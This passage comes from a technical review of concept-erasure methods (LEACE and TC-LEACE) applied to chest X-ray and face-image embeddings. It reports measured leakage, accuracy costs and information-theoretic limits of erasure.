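which is exactly what imputation from W would produce. In the example of nurses and surgeons, TC-LEACE would leave the feature as it was.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labelled with both W and Z, but applying it requires neither label. Its guarantee is only linear, like LEACE's.

### Chest X-rays

The main test uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the variable to remove is the presence of a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77 and imputation gives an AUROC of 0.886. He and colleagues computed the vectors with RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. They tested on patients whose images they had not used for the erasers or the attackers.

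| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes both common audits. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the attacker without the diagnosis scores 0.804, which is below 0.886. But an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. TC-LEACE would also appear leakier than LEACE under the second audit, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis.

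LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, and comparisons between patients with and without tubes account for 73% of that loss. The classifier's AUROC for telling a treated pneumothorax from an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. The formula predicted a loss of 0.146 from all comparisons between patients with and without tubes, but the measured loss was 0.128. The prediction was too high because LEACE's guarantee held only partly for new patients. TC-LEACE reduced the total loss to 0.042.

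Neither eraser stops non-linear attackers. With vectors from two other image models, a neural network given the diagnosis scored 0.723 and 0.731 after LEACE, and about the same after TC-LEACE. The comparison between the erasers is imprecise because only 34 images in each test set show a tube without a pneumothorax. He and colleagues counted TC-LEACE as no leakier than LEACE if its AUROC was less than 0.0785 higher, a generous margin.

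An analysis added afterwards separates the effect of the choice of target from sampling error. When He and colleagues fitted each eraser on the same vectors they released, logistic regression still detected tubes after LEACE, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The neural network's AUROC in this analysis was also lower after TC-LEACE (0.655) than after LEACE (0.740), but still well above chance.

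Residualising, which Weber and colleagues had proposed for chest X-rays, increased the leak. The neural network's AUROC within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944. Much of the average difference between patients with and without tubes comes from the pneumothorax itself, so subtracting the full difference from patients with the same diagnosis overcorrects and creates a new difference, as in the table of nurses and surgeons.

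### Faces

He and colleagues varied the association by testing 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs, with |β| from 0 to 0.684, on vectors from four image models. After LEACE, attackers who knew W detected Z with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. At least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage remained.

Most of this leakage occurs because LEACE doesn't protect against non-linear attackers, rather than because of the conflict between W and Z. Neural networks without access to W scored almost the same, 0.863 to 0.903. The theorem concerns linear attackers, which scored much lower. With vectors from CLIP, logistic regression with access to W averaged 0.579, rising to 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest association.

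The formula predicted linear classifiers' loss from comparisons between groups of Z well, with an error of about 0.003 for predictions made before erasure. The measured loss averaged only 0.011 to 0.014. In the most strongly associated third of pairs it was 0.031 to 0.039, and TC-LEACE reduced that loss by about two thirds. For weakly associated pairs, TC-LEACE was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage over LEACE wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

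### How much can a perfectly erased representation keep?

If a classifier's predictions are independent of Z, it predicts W = 1 for the same share t of both groups. In a group where the true share is π, the error rate is then at least |π − t|. The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least |β| and average at least |β|/2. For the nurses and surgeons, the average is at least 40%, so no classifier built on fully erased vectors, whichever eraser produced them, can be right more than 60% of the time. He and colleagues mention such unavoidable errors as a known result for fair representations.

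*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information about X as a whole can survive. An erased vector that is independent of Z can carry at most H(X | Z) bits about X, the same ceiling that appears in the theory of the conditional autoencoder. The paper also gives limits for imperfect erasure, based on earlier work on privacy. If the erased vectors must keep at least u bits about X, the smallest possible leak ε(u) satisfies

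max(0, u − H(X | Z)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u × I(X; Z)/H(X).

Suppose X is one of four equally likely vectors, two from each group of Z. Then H(X) is 2 bits, and H(X | Z) and I(X; Z) are 1 bit each. A perfect eraser can keep 1 bit by pairing each vector from one group with a vector from the other and giving both the same code. An eraser that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits about Z, and the best one leaks at most 0.75.

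The results assume that there are finitely many possible vectors, more of them than there are values of Z, and that no vector occurs in two groups. To reach the ceiling, the groups must also have the same list of probabilities, though not for the same vectors, so that a one-to-one map can match them. When the lists differ, the paper's eraser assigns codes partly at random, which still hides Z but loses more information. The paper's simulations match this. On word vectors and text embeddings, the eraser had to estimate the distributions from samples. It leaked less than FaRM and KRaM while keeping a similar amount of information, but without the guarantee.

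All bits count equally toward the ceiling, so reaching it may not help with the task. In the example of the nurses and surgeons, the one-to-one map produces the code described earlier, which reaches the ceiling but contains no information about profession.

### Do better representations lower the cost?

Akbari and colleagues are more optimistic. They take the small loss of profession accuracy on DeepSeek's vectors, mentioned earlier, as a sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. If a model stores gender and profession in separate parts of the vector, an eraser can remove one with less damage to the other.

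The formula for the loss partly supports them. With β fixed at 0.5, the AUROC for pairs that follow the association rises from 0.74 to 0.88 to 0.94 as the AUROC within groups rises from 0.90 to 0.99 to 0.999. A model that separates the task classes more clearly therefore loses less from linear erasure. TC-LEACE may barely reduce such a model's task performance, because it harms the task only where the directions it removes overlap with the direction that separates the classes.

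The argument has a limit for full independence, because the minimum error of |β|/2 depends on the population, not the model. The DeepSeek result is consistent with this minimum, which applies to the total error rather than the increase in error. A profession classifier that already makes many mistakes may therefore not have to make many more.

Sometimes data collection creates the association, as in the deliberately skewed samples of tweets. Rebalancing the sample before fitting the eraser removes the conflict. If the association is real, the choice of target depends on whether it is acceptable for people to infer Z from W. A hospital that shares vectors for diagnosing pneumothorax has accepted that people can infer something about treatment from a diagnosis, so it should erase treatment information within each diagnosis. A recruiter who wants to select men and women at equal rates has not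 accepted the corresponding inference, so they need overall independence even though it lowers accuracy.
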